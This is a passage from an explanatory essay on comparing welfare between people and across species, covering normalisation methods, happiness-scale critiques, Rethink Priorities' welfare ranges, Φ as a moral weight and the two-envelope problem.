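We can learn more about Ben from his choices between gambles, but not how his pleasure and pain compare with another person's. Suppose $x$ is 4 and $y$ is 7 on his scale, and he is indifferent between $x$ and an even chance of $y$ or a third option $z$. Then $x$ is halfway between $y$ and $z$, so $z$ must be 1. If we multiply all three numbers by ten, 40 is still halfway between 70 and 10, so the new numbers fit the same choices.

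John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, and society respects any preference that everyone shares, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't provide the weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide that person's weight by ten, the ranking stays the same. Karni and Weymark (2024) report Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi hadn't justified utilitarianism, which is meaningful only if we can compare people's utilities.

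### Three ways to set the exchange rate

Harsanyi also suggested that we imagine changing places. An impartial observer chooses between $x$ and $y$ with an equal chance of becoming Ann or Ben, with that person's tastes. On our original numbers, the observer can expect 7 from $x$ and 3.5 from $y$, so $x$ is better. But an observer who thinks that Ben's feelings are ten times as strong expects 25 and 35, and chooses $y$. Harsanyi thought that observers would agree if they knew how biology and upbringing had shaped each person, because people are otherwise alike in how they react. This similarity is plausible for many pains, but it is still an assumption, and imagination is a poor test of it because an observer who pictures being Ben may attribute their own feelings to him.

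Another method is to rescale everyone by the same rule. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. With only $x$ and $y$ available, Ann's and Ben's preferences then cancel out. Variance normalisation instead gives each person's numbers an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two rules can disagree, as they do with these four options:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
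|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | **0.72** |
| $y$ | 1 | 10 | **1.1** | 0.58 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.65 |
| $w$ | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Ann's numbers vary less, so equalizing the variances stretches her scale more and $x$ wins. If $z$ and $w$ become unavailable, $x$ and $y$ tie under both rules, even though nobody's feelings about $x$ or $y$ have changed.

Range normalisation also assumes part of what it is meant to measure. If the range covers every experience a person could have, the rule makes everyone's capacity for welfare equal, and the Brahmin is wrong by definition. If it covers only the available options, the rule assumes that each decision matters equally to everyone. Suppose the worst option for Ann is untreated cluster headaches, and the worst for Ben is a dull afternoon. Both options score 0, and moving either person from their worst option to their best counts as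 a gain of 1.

The cluster headaches make it hard to accept the defence that the rule is meant to be fair, like equal votes, rather than to measure feelings. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* summarises Daniel Hausman's argument that if welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, there is no morally acceptable way to compare it between people. Hausman takes this as a reason to doubt that account of welfare, since most moral views need such comparisons.

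Sen's own proposal was partial comparability. We may not know the exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, but we may know roughly what it is. If one of Ben's units is worth $k$ of Ann's, then $x$ is better when

$$10 + 4k > 7k,$$

which means that $k$ must be less than about 3.3. If we are confident that $k$ lies between a half and 2, $x$ wins at every rate we allow. If $k$ could be as high as 5, we can't rank the two options.

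Sen's example was Nero, who according to legend burned Rome for his own pleasure. If Nero gained 100 units and a million Romans lost 10 each, each of his units would have to be worth more than 100,000 of theirs for the fire to be an improvement. We can reject that without knowing the exact rate. Partial comparability explains why extreme cases seem obvious while close ones don't, but it leaves some options unranked. It also doesn't determine how wide the limits on $k$ should be, so we still need evidence about people to justify them.

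### Happiness surveys

Many researchers ask people how happy they are instead of studying their choices. The possible answers are often only "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that such answers rarely show which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups. The first has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Relabel each level $h$ as $e^h$, which keeps everyone in the same order and makes steps at the top larger than steps at the bottom. The average of a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes

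$$e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}.$$

The averages are now about 3.08 for the first group and 3.67 for the second, so the second group is now happier on average. Nobody's survey answer changes, because we also relabel the boundaries between answers. Whenever two groups differ in both average and spread, a relabelling of this kind or its mirror image reverses their order.

Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. One was the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but national happiness doesn't rise with national income. On a scale where happiness follows a bell curve, American surveys from 1973 to 2006 show average happiness falling slightly as income per head rose. Happiness also became less spread out, so a relabelling that stretches the bottom of the scale can reverse the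 trend.

The trend becomes flat if the scale is stretched so that a small step at the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" represents about twice as much happiness as the same step at the boundary between "pretty happy" and "very happy". For a statistically significant rise at the usual 5 per cent level, it would have to represent more than nine times as much. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that Americans became less happy, since a factor of two is easy to believe, but they don't give good evidence of a rise either, since a factor of nine is much harder to believe. Any limit we can put on the spacing would narrow the range of conclusions, even if we never found the exact scale.

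Groups may also use the answer words differently. When a question had four or more possible answers, Bond and Lang could line up each group's first two boundaries between answers and check whether the next one fell in the same place. It didn't in any of the cases they tested. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in every group, possibly after relabelling the scale, so a mismatch could mean that this assumption is wrong rather than that groups use the words differently.

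In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predicted what they did later. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades. A single number for how someone felt about their job, partner or home was a better predictor of whether they would leave than a combined set of economic and social facts about them. The chance of leaving fell in nearly equal steps as the number rose.

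This pattern would be very surprising if people chose their numbers arbitrarily. It supports treating the steps between numbers as roughly even, which makes the more extreme relabellings less plausible. But the chance of leaving a job needn't be proportional to how bad the job feels. Also, if two people both answer 3 and are equally likely to resign, one may still suffer more than the other but have more to lose by leaving.

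In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tested directly whether people use scales in the same way. They gave more than 3,000 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone, including some that asked them to rate simple images. People's answers differed substantially, and the differences were related to characteristics such as age. Correcting for these differences changed some conclusions about wellbeing.

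Researchers can't give two people the same grief to rate, but they can show them the same images. If Ann rates every image two points higher than Ben does, we have some reason to subtract two points from her happiness score before comparing it with his. This correction works as long as the images look the same to both of them and Ann is as generous in scoring feelings as she is in scoring images.

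## How have researchers compared welfare across species?

Ann and Ben can rate the same pictures, so researchers can find out whether one of them simply gives higher scores. Researchers can't ask a hen or a shrimp for ratings. Animals also have different senses from ours, which makes it hard to give two species the same experience. And some species may be able to feel pleasure and pain much more intensely than others.

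The philosopher Heather Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, imagines a zoo manager who can buy either logs for ten lungfish to hide among or a heated rock for a lion. To improve the animals' welfare as much as possible, the manager needs to know whether the lion would gain more than the ten lungfish together.

### Two otters

Browning explains the difficulty with two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose we give them both some crayfish, then combine each otter's calls and changes in heart rate into a score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or she may just be more excitable and show the same enjoyment more strongly. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

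To get any further, we have to assume that the otters are alike in one of these respects. Suppose that across all conditions Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If we assume that both otters have the same *capacity* for feeling, we can apply range normalisation and work out how far up their own scale each of them is:

$$\frac{200-15}{350-15} \approx 0.55, \qquad \frac{100-2}{180-2} \approx 0.55.$$

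On this assumption, they enjoy the crayfish equally. If we instead assume they have the same *response*, so that a given score means the same amount of feeling in both, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much.

Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history support the first assumption. The second needs evidence that feelings affect the two animals' bodies in the same way, but in different species they often don't. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do it out of fear. Tethering lowers the level of certain stress hormones in bulls but raises it in pigs. If one animal reacts more strongly on many measures that work through separate mechanisms, the difference more likely comes from the feeling itself.

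Browning thinks that we can often justify one or both of these assumptions within a species, but that we can't currently justify either when comparing the lion and the lungfish.

### From a welfare range to an estimate

A being's capacity for welfare is its welfare range (the gap between its best and worst momentary welfare) multiplied by its lifespan. An animal with half a human's range that lives for 10 years has one sixteenth the capacity of a human who lives for 80. But most practical decisions, such as whether to move hens out of cages, concern a change over a fixed period, so lifespan doesn't affect the comparison.

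The research organisation Rethink Priorities measures such changes against the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a unit that health economists use for the loss of one year of healthy human life. It takes the "best" human state to be the average welfare of an average healthy person, not the greatest joy a person could feel. The benefit to one animal is then

$$p \times R \times \Delta \times T,$$

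where $p$ is the probability that the animal is sentient (able to feel good or bad), $R$ is its welfare range relative to a human's if it is, $\Delta$ is the improvement as a share of the negative half of that range, and $T$ is the time in years.

Suppose a hen has an 80 per cent chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.1. In a cage she is half as badly off as she could be, and in a barn a quarter as badly off. A year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.02 years of healthy human life, so moving fifty hens for a year is worth one year of healthy human life.

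This calculation assumes that humans and hens can both feel as bad as they can feel good. If we leave out the probability of sentience, the same range of 0.1 can give different answers:

| Human welfare | Hen welfare | Benefit per hen per year, in DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 100 | −5 to 5 | 0.0125 |
| 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 0.0225 |

The second row follows the convention that no human state is worse than death, as Rethink Priorities did in an earlier version of the example. That version lists 0.225 for the third case, but the figure should be 0.0225, because a quarter of 9 is 2.25, which is then divided by 100.

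### The Moral Weight Project

One way to compare species is to ask people what trade-offs they would accept. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* describes two online surveys that asked how many animals are worth as much as one human. The median answer for chickens was 500 in one survey and 25 in the other. In a third survey, of 490 people, some valued every animal as much as a human, while others valued animals quadrillions of times less. The answers also depend on which animals people like, and people tend to favour large mammals with big eyes.

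Rethink Priorities therefore built its estimates from evidence about what animals can do. Its Moral Weight Project ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and covered 11 farmed species. It made four assumptions:

- We should do whatever produces the most good (utilitarianism).
- Only good and bad feelings contribute to welfare (hedonism).
- Pleasures and pains of equal intensity affect welfare equally, in opposite directions (symmetry).
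- Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them (unitarianism).

There is no agreed objective measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers asked what feelings are for. Feelings may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. Each of these functions may be linked to complex thought, complex decisions and a rich emotional life. The researchers searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate these, such as parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning (the ability to drop a rewarded behaviour and switch to another).

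Laura Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned the traits into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait. "Likely yes" stands for a probability between 75 and 100 per cent, "lean yes" for 50 to 75, "lean no" for 25 to 50, and "likely no" for 0 to 25. An unknown trait counts as absent.
2. A computer picks a probability from the right band, then decides at random whether the animal has the trait, scoring it 1 or 0. It does this 10,000 times.
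3. It adds up the scores, giving five times the usual weight to the traits the team was most confident about, and applies a formula to the total.
4. It divides the result by the human result, assuming that humans have every trait.
5. It adjusts for how fast the animal's experience may run, then multiplies by the probability that the animal is sentient.
6. It repeats all this for eight models, which use different traits and formulas, and mixes the results in equal shares.

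The choice of formula strongly affects an animal's estimated welfare range. Suppose there are 20 equally weighted traits, ten to do with feeling and ten with thinking. Humans have all 20, and an animal has six of the feeling traits and three of the thinking traits. A simple count gives the animal a range of 9/20, or 0.45. Another model cubes the totals, which gives 0.09. Dividing the feeling score by the thinking score, on the idea that thought dilutes feeling, gives the animal 2 and a human 1, so the animal's range is double ours.

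The team started with probabilities of sentience that three researchers had estimated in 2019. It raised an animal's probability if the animal had more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in people do, and lowered it if the animal had fewer. If people can be conditioned without being aware of it, for example, conditioning in a fly is weak evidence that the fly feels anything. The median probabilities were 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.42 for bees and 0.33 for salmon.

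These are the published welfare ranges, with the human range set to 1, beside Duffy's results without neuron counts. Brackets show the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Animal | Published median | Median without neuron counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 (0.005–1.031) | 0.565 (0.199–1.069) |
| Chicken | 0.332 (0.002–0.869) | 0.368 (0.086–0.892) |
| Octopus | 0.213 (0.004–1.471) | 0.271 (0.037–1.528) |
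| Bee | 0.071 (0–0.461) | 0.100 (0.006–0.470) |
| Salmon | 0.056 (0–0.513) | 0.079 (0.004–0.602) |
| Shrimp | 0.031 (0–1.149) | 0.045 (0.001–1.222) |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. The chicken's figure measures the intensity of feelings at a moment, not the value of a life, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

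The median can also mislead. In Duffy's results with neuron counts, the shrimp's median is 0.029 but its mean is 0.19, because a few simulations gave very high values. Someone who wants to maximise expected welfare needs the mean. The mean also depends on whether we express welfare in human or shrimp units, a difficulty known as the two-envelope problem.

Rethink Priorities estimated a larger welfare range for bees than for salmon, though it finds this implausible. It kept the result because the two intervals overlap heavily and it knew of no correction that wasn't arbitrary. The result may be partly due to the starting probabilities of sentience. The 2019 estimates didn't include salmon, so the team gave salmon the same starting probability as crabs, which was lower than the one for bees.

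It describes all the numbers as placeholders. Its broader judgement, stated with 65 per cent confidence, is that if hedonism is true and these animals are sentient, the pigs, chickens and fish are within a factor of ten of humans.

### Neuron counts

A much simpler method is to count neurons. According to Duffy's figures, a pig has about 0.5 per cent as many as a human, a chicken 0.24 per cent and a shrimp 0.0001 per cent. If the intensity of feeling is proportional to the number of neurons, a chicken's welfare range is about 0.0024 of a human's, less than a hundredth of the published median.

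Animals with more neurons might have more intense feelings, since feelings depend on neurons and a larger group of neurons could produce a stronger signal. But an animal might use extra neurons to control a bigger body or to distinguish more kinds of pain, without any of its pains hurting more. The human cerebellum has many neurons but seems to add little to experience. Brain scans do show more activity in people who report more intense pain, but this is evidence about how active neurons are rather than how many there are.

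Even if the number of neurons matters, intensity may not be proportional to it. If intensity grew with the square root of the number, a chicken would have about 0.05 of the human welfare range. If it grew with the logarithm, a shrimp with 86,000 neurons would have about 0.45 of the range of a human with 86 billion. Deriving a welfare range from a neuron count therefore requires defending a rule for converting one into the other, and some rules would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

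Rethink Priorities compromised by including direct proportionality to neuron count as a ninth model, with the same weight as the others. This explains the very low figures in the published intervals. Roughly 11 per cent of the simulated values for pigs come from this model, including all of the lowest 5 per cent. Adding it cut the bottom of the pig's interval from 0.199 to 0.005 but lowered the median by only about 0.05. Much of the interval's width therefore reflects disagreement between methods, and better data about pigs might not narrow it.

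### How fast experience runs

If an animal has more experience in a minute than we do, a minute of pain may be worse for it than for us. To estimate how much experience an animal has in a minute, researchers have used its critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. An animal whose frequency is twice ours might have roughly twice as much experience in a minute.

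Jason Schukraft, who studied this for Rethink Priorities, gave a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and a 40 per cent chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks the rate under ideal conditions. Multiplying these gives the 28 per cent in Duffy's calculation. If we average over the two possibilities, an animal with twice our flicker-fusion frequency has its range multiplied by

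$$0.72 \times 1 + 0.28 \times 2 = 1.28.$$

This is one way an animal can end up with a range above 1, even though humans have every trait by assumption.

The evidence that flicker fusion measures the speed of experience is weak. A bird that catches insects in flight needs fast vision whether or not its pain seems to last longer. An animal that takes in more moments per second might perceive a minute in finer detail without the minute feeling longer, just as a film shot at 48 frames a second is smoother than one shot at 24 but lasts the same time. The adjustment also changes what the published number means, because a welfare range is supposed to describe a single moment. Someone who uses these ranges and then increases an animal's hours of pain to account for faster experience would count its speed twice.

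### Does a list of traits measure intensity?

Critics object that the project counts traits without a theory of how those traits make feelings more intense. An animal with half the listed traits doesn't obviously have feelings half as strong as an animal with all of them. The result also depends on how much each trait counts. An animal with five of ten traits scores 0.5 if they all count equally, but if one of the traits it lacks counts ten times as much as each of the others, it scores 5/19, or about 0.26.

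Rethink Priorities replies that every trait on the list matters to intensity on at least one theory of feeling or version of hedonism. Because it can't independently check the final estimates, it also thinks including too many traits is better than including too few. This is a reasonable way to avoid relying on one theory, but there is no independent check on the total either. Since humans are assumed to get the maximum score, it is safest to treat a simple count as a measure of how much an animal resembles us on traits we chose.

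Gaps in the evidence bias the scores in both directions. Treating unknown traits as absent lowers the scores of animals that few people have studied. But Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that evidence of an animal *lacking* a trait is rare, which may leave the scores too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this could justify a discount of 25 to 50 per cent, but not 90 per cent. The least studied traits include many of the emotional ones, which seem closest to what the project is meant to measure.

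Other critics think the numbers are too favourable to animals. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that even if chickens and humans turned out to have equal ranges, this wouldn't by itself show that the project's assumptions were wrong. If hedonism is true, planning a career or understanding a novel adds to welfare only through how it feels, and people may have a wider variety of feelings than chickens without having stronger ones. Readers who reject hedonism can lower the estimates, but Rethink Priorities thinks they should lower them by about two thirds at most, because feelings are important on most other theories of welfare too.

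Some philosophers, such as Višak (2022), argue that sentient animals of different species have the same capacity for welfare, whatever their cognitive abilities. This contradicts what Faria (2024) calls the prevailing Difference View in a review of Višak's book, *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*. Rethink Priorities built an "Equality Model" but left it out of the published mixture because critics might have accused the organisation of biasing the results in favour of animals.

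*Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that came out of the project, uses the model again. Fischer announced it in *New Open Access Book*. The book gives 60 per cent of the weight to a simple count of traits, 30 per cent to a neurophysiological model and 10 per cent to equality. The weight on equality has a large effect on the estimates for small animals. If there is a one in ten chance that every sentient animal has a range of 1, then no species can have a mean range below 0.1, assuming it is sentient, even if the other two models put its range near zero. Raising the weight to 20 per cent would double that minimum. Researchers can defend such weights as honest guesses, but they won't find out which weight is right by studying animals such as shrimp more closely.

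Browning makes the more basic objection that estimating capacity from brain size, neuron counts or cognitive complexity is a special case of her second assumption, that of similar response. To compare a pig with a shrimp this way, we have to assume that the proxy corresponds to the same amount of feeling in both species. Adding more traits doesn't remove this assumption, which needs stronger support the more distantly related the species are. Rethink Priorities is right that evidence about animals' abilities is a better guide than our sympathies, but that evidence could still be too weak to establish a ratio between species' capacities.

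Browning doesn't conclude that we should give up on such comparisons, since how confident we need to be depends on the decision. Some decisions would be the same under any plausible ratio. For the others, she suggests using a moral rule instead, such as giving the lungfish's best life and the lion's best life equal importance. The zoo manager could follow that rule without knowing which animal feels more.

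### Time in pain

The Welfare Footprint Project, founded by Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, estimates how long animals spend in pain without first estimating a welfare range. It uses four grades of pain, defined mainly by how far the pain disrupts an animal's life:

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time.
- Hurtful pain keeps returning to the animal's attention and makes it less active.
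- Disabling pain takes over, so that the animal stops most of what it would normally do.
- Excruciating pain is more than the animal can bear, even briefly.

Researchers divide an injury into phases and use the animal's behaviour, its physiology and its response to painkillers to judge how likely each grade of pain is in each phase. Suppose a broken bone hurts a hen for ten days, and she is awake for 16 hours a day. For the first two days, the pain has a 75 per cent chance of being disabling and a 25 per cent chance of being hurtful. For the other eight, it is equally likely to be hurtful or annoying. The expected total is 24 hours of disabling pain, 72 of hurtful pain and 64 of annoying pain. If half the hens in a flock break a bone, the averages per hen are 12, 36 and 32 hours. Researchers add up these averages for every injury and illness to get totals for each farming system.

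These totals are easier to check than a welfare range because a vet who disagrees can propose a different probability for a particular phase. But the grades are ordinal, so hours in one grade don't convert into hours in another. A reform that spares a hen 12 hours of disabling pain is better than one that spares her 100 hours of annoying pain if disabling pain is ten times as bad (120 against 100), but worse if it is five times as bad (60 against 100).

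The totals also don't show how one species compares with another. A pain counts as disabling because of what it stops that animal from doing, so a pig and a shrimp can both be in disabling pain even if the pig feels far more. An hour of the shrimp's pain equals an hour of the pig's only if the two animals have the same capacity for feeling.

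## Would a measure of consciousness settle how much a mind matters?

Suppose someone invented a meter that displayed one number for any mind, whether a pig's, a shrimp's or a computer's. It would be tempting to use the number as a moral weight. That step needs three premises:

- **Common scale:** the number has the same unit and the same zero for every mind.
- **Relevance:** it tracks something that matters morally.
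- **Proportion:** twice as much of that thing means twice the moral weight.

Kilograms put an elephant and a person on a common scale. The elephant may weigh seventy times as much, but nobody thinks its pain counts seventy times as much, because mass isn't morally relevant. Happiness is morally relevant, but ratings of it lack a common scale.

### Φ as a moral weight

Integrated information theory provides the best candidate for a common scale. If the theory is right about what an experience is, its measure, Φ, has the same unit and the same zero point for every system.

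Supporters of the theory have drawn ethical conclusions from it, but mainly about questions other than how much a mind matters. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi and colleagues argue that conscious beings, rather than their neurons, cause their own willed actions and are responsible for them. Christof Koch has argued that humans are not the centre of the ethical universe, because many other creatures are conscious too. We could accept both views and still deny that a mind with twice the Φ has twice as strong a claim to our help.

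Whether Φ is morally relevant depends partly on whether a conscious being must be able to feel pleasure or displeasure to have moral status. David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, conscious creatures that can feel neither, and thinks they have moral status because all conscious beings do. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, agrees that only conscious beings have moral status, but argues that any good explanation of why unconscious beings lack it will also exclude Vulcans. If Smithies is right, a Vulcan could have a far higher Φ than we do and no moral status. If Chalmers is right, a Φ above zero may be enough for moral status, but it doesn't follow that a higher Φ gives a being more of it.

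Proportion is the hardest premise to defend. When someone with a toothache walks from a dark, quiet room into a busy market, their experience gains many sights and sounds, so their Φ would probably rise, but the tooth doesn't hurt more. Severe pain can also push everything else out of mind, in which case Φ might fall as the suffering got worse. Twice the Φ therefore doesn't mean twice the suffering. To compare two pains, a supporter of the theory would have to find the part of each experience's structure that makes the pain feel bad.

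Φ might instead work as a multiplier. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that a larger mind that is "more conscious" could contain more feeling than a smaller one, even when both feel at maximum intensity. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises a similar question about pains of equal intensity. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* describes one argument for weighting by size, which is that a large brain could be split into two separate individuals. An argument against is that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. Even if we accept a multiplier, we still need an argument that it should be Φ.

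If Φ were used as a moral weight, the six-unit lattice with a Φ of 11,452 would count about 1,500 times as much as the six-unit ring with a Φ of 7.65, although we have no evidence that either feels anything good or bad. A large enough version of one of Aaronson's networks would outweigh a child. A supporter of the measure can say that the network is conscious but has no pleasures or pains to weigh. That reply is sensible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use Φ as a moral weight.

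Φ could also vary enormously between people. Adding one unit to a system more than squares the largest possible number of relations, so if Φ grew even roughly that fast, a person with a slightly larger complex could outweigh a city's whole population. Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, makes this objection to weights that rise extremely steeply with the number of neurons, because someone with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else could outweigh all other humans combined. Using the logarithm of Φ would shrink the differences, but we would be choosing it because it fits what we already believe about people's moral weights.

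### Zero for insects

Λ is much less suitable as a moral weight because it has no single total and leaves feelings out. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give insects a Λ of zero because they think insects lack complex attitudes, not because of any study of how insects respond to injury. We could conclude from this that insects can't suffer only if suffering required such attitudes, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu don't argue that it does.

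The same problem arises with young children, who fail the Sally test because, according to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, their cognitive consciousness is low. If Λ were a moral weight, a toddler's burn would count less than an adult's because the toddler has simpler beliefs.

Λ has more to do with whether a being can act morally than with whether it can suffer. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's worked example is an agent applying the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when harm is permissible as a side effect of doing good. A high score might be evidence that a being can reason about right and wrong, and that we can therefore hold it responsible. A newborn can't reason this way, but how we treat it still matters.

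### Equal interests and unequal status

Peter Singer and others hold that moral status doesn't come in degrees, so equal interests deserve equal consideration. On this view, if a pig and a person feel equally intense pain for the same length of time, their pains count equally. A being that can feel more strongly may still have more at stake.

Shelly Kagan holds that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities, so the same pain counts for more in a being with higher status. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from Rethink Priorities, expresses both Kagan's view and Singer's using "status-adjusted welfare", which is a being's welfare multiplied by its status. For Singer, the multiplier is 1 for everyone. On Kagan's view, if a pig's status were half a person's, 10 units of pain in the pig would count as 5.

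This calculation could count a measure of capacity twice. Suppose a pig's worst pain is half as intense as a person's, and we also halve the pig's moral status because of its smaller capacity for welfare. Its worst pain then counts a quarter as much as a person's. Some theories make moral status depend partly on capacity, so counting capacity twice isn't necessarily a mistake, but it needs a moral defence that the measurement can't provide.

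On many rights-based views, a being's moral status doesn't depend on how much it experiences. Light sedation may reduce how much a patient experiences, but it doesn't make a surgeon any more entitled to operate without consent. A measure of consciousness would still help determine whether an unresponsive patient was conscious at all. Even a reading of zero might not rule out moral status, since Kagan discusses it for artificial agents that have goals but no consciousness.

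### The two-envelope problem

Someone unsure which of these views is right might try taking an average. Suppose a chicken's moral weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 human. The average is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55.$$

We could instead ask how many chickens a human is worth. The answer is equally likely to be 10 or 1, so the average is 5.5, and a chicken is worth 1/5.5, or about 0.18, of a human. We started with the same beliefs but gave a chicken a third of the weight it had in the first calculation. If we can spare either one person or three chickens a similar harm, the chickens count as 1.65 humans on the first calculation and about 0.55 on the second.

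The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call the amount inside $x$. The other seems equally likely to contain $x/2$ or $2x$, for an average of $1.25x$, so you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, illustrates the error with envelopes containing $10 and $20. Switching loses $10 if $x$ is 20 and gains $10 if $x$ is 10, so there is no advantage. The mistake is to treat $x$ as the same amount in both cases.

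The chicken calculations also differ in whether they fix the human's value or the chicken's. Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem if our uncertainty is factual. Suppose only pleasure and pain matter, and we know how much a human feels but not how much a chicken does. We should then fix the human's value and use 0.55. If we instead knew how much a chicken feels but not how much a human does, we should fix the chicken's value.

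He thinks moral uncertainty is different. Suppose one view counts a human ten times as much as a chicken, and another counts them equally. Each view fixes only the ratio, so we can multiply all of one view's numbers by ten without changing what it recommends:

| | Human | Chicken | Human, after rescaling | Chicken, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans count ten times as much | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
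| Both count equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 1 |

Even a perfect measure of how much a chicken feels wouldn't give us a way to scale two moral views against each other. The difficulty is the same as in adding Ann's utilities to Ben's without a common unit.

The choice of which species' value to hold fixed can affect how large amounts of money are spent. In 2018 the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky considered someone who thinks there is an even chance that chickens count 1 per cent as much as humans and an even chance that they don't count at all. If we fix the human's value, chickens have an average weight of 0.5 per cent, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens does more good than one that helps 1,000 people. If we fix the chicken's value instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and the average is so high that the grant for people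 does more good.

### What should we hold fixed?

The proposed solutions can disagree about whether to help the person or the three chickens:

| Proposal | Fixed unit | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure everything in human terms | A human's welfare | The chickens, by 1.65 to 1 |
| Measure everything in chicken terms | A chicken's welfare | The person, by 5.5 to 3 |
| Use several human reference points | A particular human pleasure, preference or other reason, each in turn | Depends on how we combine the results |
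| Zero-one rule | The gap between the worst and best outcomes on each moral view | The person, by 0.51 to 0.49 |
| Moral parliament | None | Each view gets a share of the resources or bargains for it |

St. Jules, in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for measuring moral weight in human terms because we know what suffering is from our own experience. If we learned that people have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, our headaches wouldn't matter any less. We are asking how far chickens have something like what we have, which is a factual question. If we fixed the chicken's value instead, any chance that chickens don't matter at all would make the average value of a human, measured in chickens, infinite or undefined.

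Shiller uses a similar argument to defend Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. The models all set a human at 1 and non-existence at 0, and all assume hedonism, so they differ only in how they relate traits to feelings. How bad a pricked finger feels doesn't depend on which model is right. He admits that this argument assumes we have direct access to how much we can suffer.

The defence works well for factual uncertainty. It is weaker for uncertainty between moral views, because a view that counts a human ten times as much as a chicken might mean either that chickens matter less than we thought or that humans matter more. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* objects that many people don't think a human life has the same value on every moral view. A chicken that could reason about ethics might also start from its own pain and conclude that a human is worth 5.5 chickens. St. Jules accepts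 that such disagreements could arise, but thinks they are no worse than other moral disagreements.

The problem can arise even within one person. Suppose a pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as an unfulfilled wish. Whichever one we hold fixed, the expected importance of the other is 1.25 times as great. St. Jules therefore suggests repeating the whole calculation from several human reference points, then combining the results with a moral parliament if they have no common unit.

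Tomasik prefers a parliament from the start. In his version, each view is like a faction that bargains with the others or spends its share of the money on its own projects. This avoids an arbitrary exchange rate between views, but it still requires deciding how many seats each view gets. The zero-one rule, which is range normalisation applied to moral views, avoids that but has odd results. Under that rule, someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals should probably be selfish, because it is easier to bring one life close to its best state than to do so for every animal.

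### Running the same mind twice

Computers also raise the question of how many experiences there are. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one, and argues that they have two. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so on hedonistic grounds the copying would not be wrong. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on that view nobody could ever add any pain.

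Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He assumes, as supporters of IIT would not, that a computer running the right program is conscious, and imagines dividing one as follows:

1. Current flows through the computer's copper wires as it runs the program.
2. We imagine a plane running along the middle of every wire and other component. This changes nothing.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
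4. We move the two halves apart, which gives us two computers running the same program.

Bostrom thinks the second mind appears at step 3, because each half could then respond to different inputs on its own. But insulation can be partial, and a computer's components can be partly reliable. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, and on one run every output happens to be right. We can make the gates less and less reliable until their outputs are random and match the program only by luck. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience suddenly vanishes at some exact level of reliability, so he suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls gradually, and that a system might produce 0.85 of a mind.

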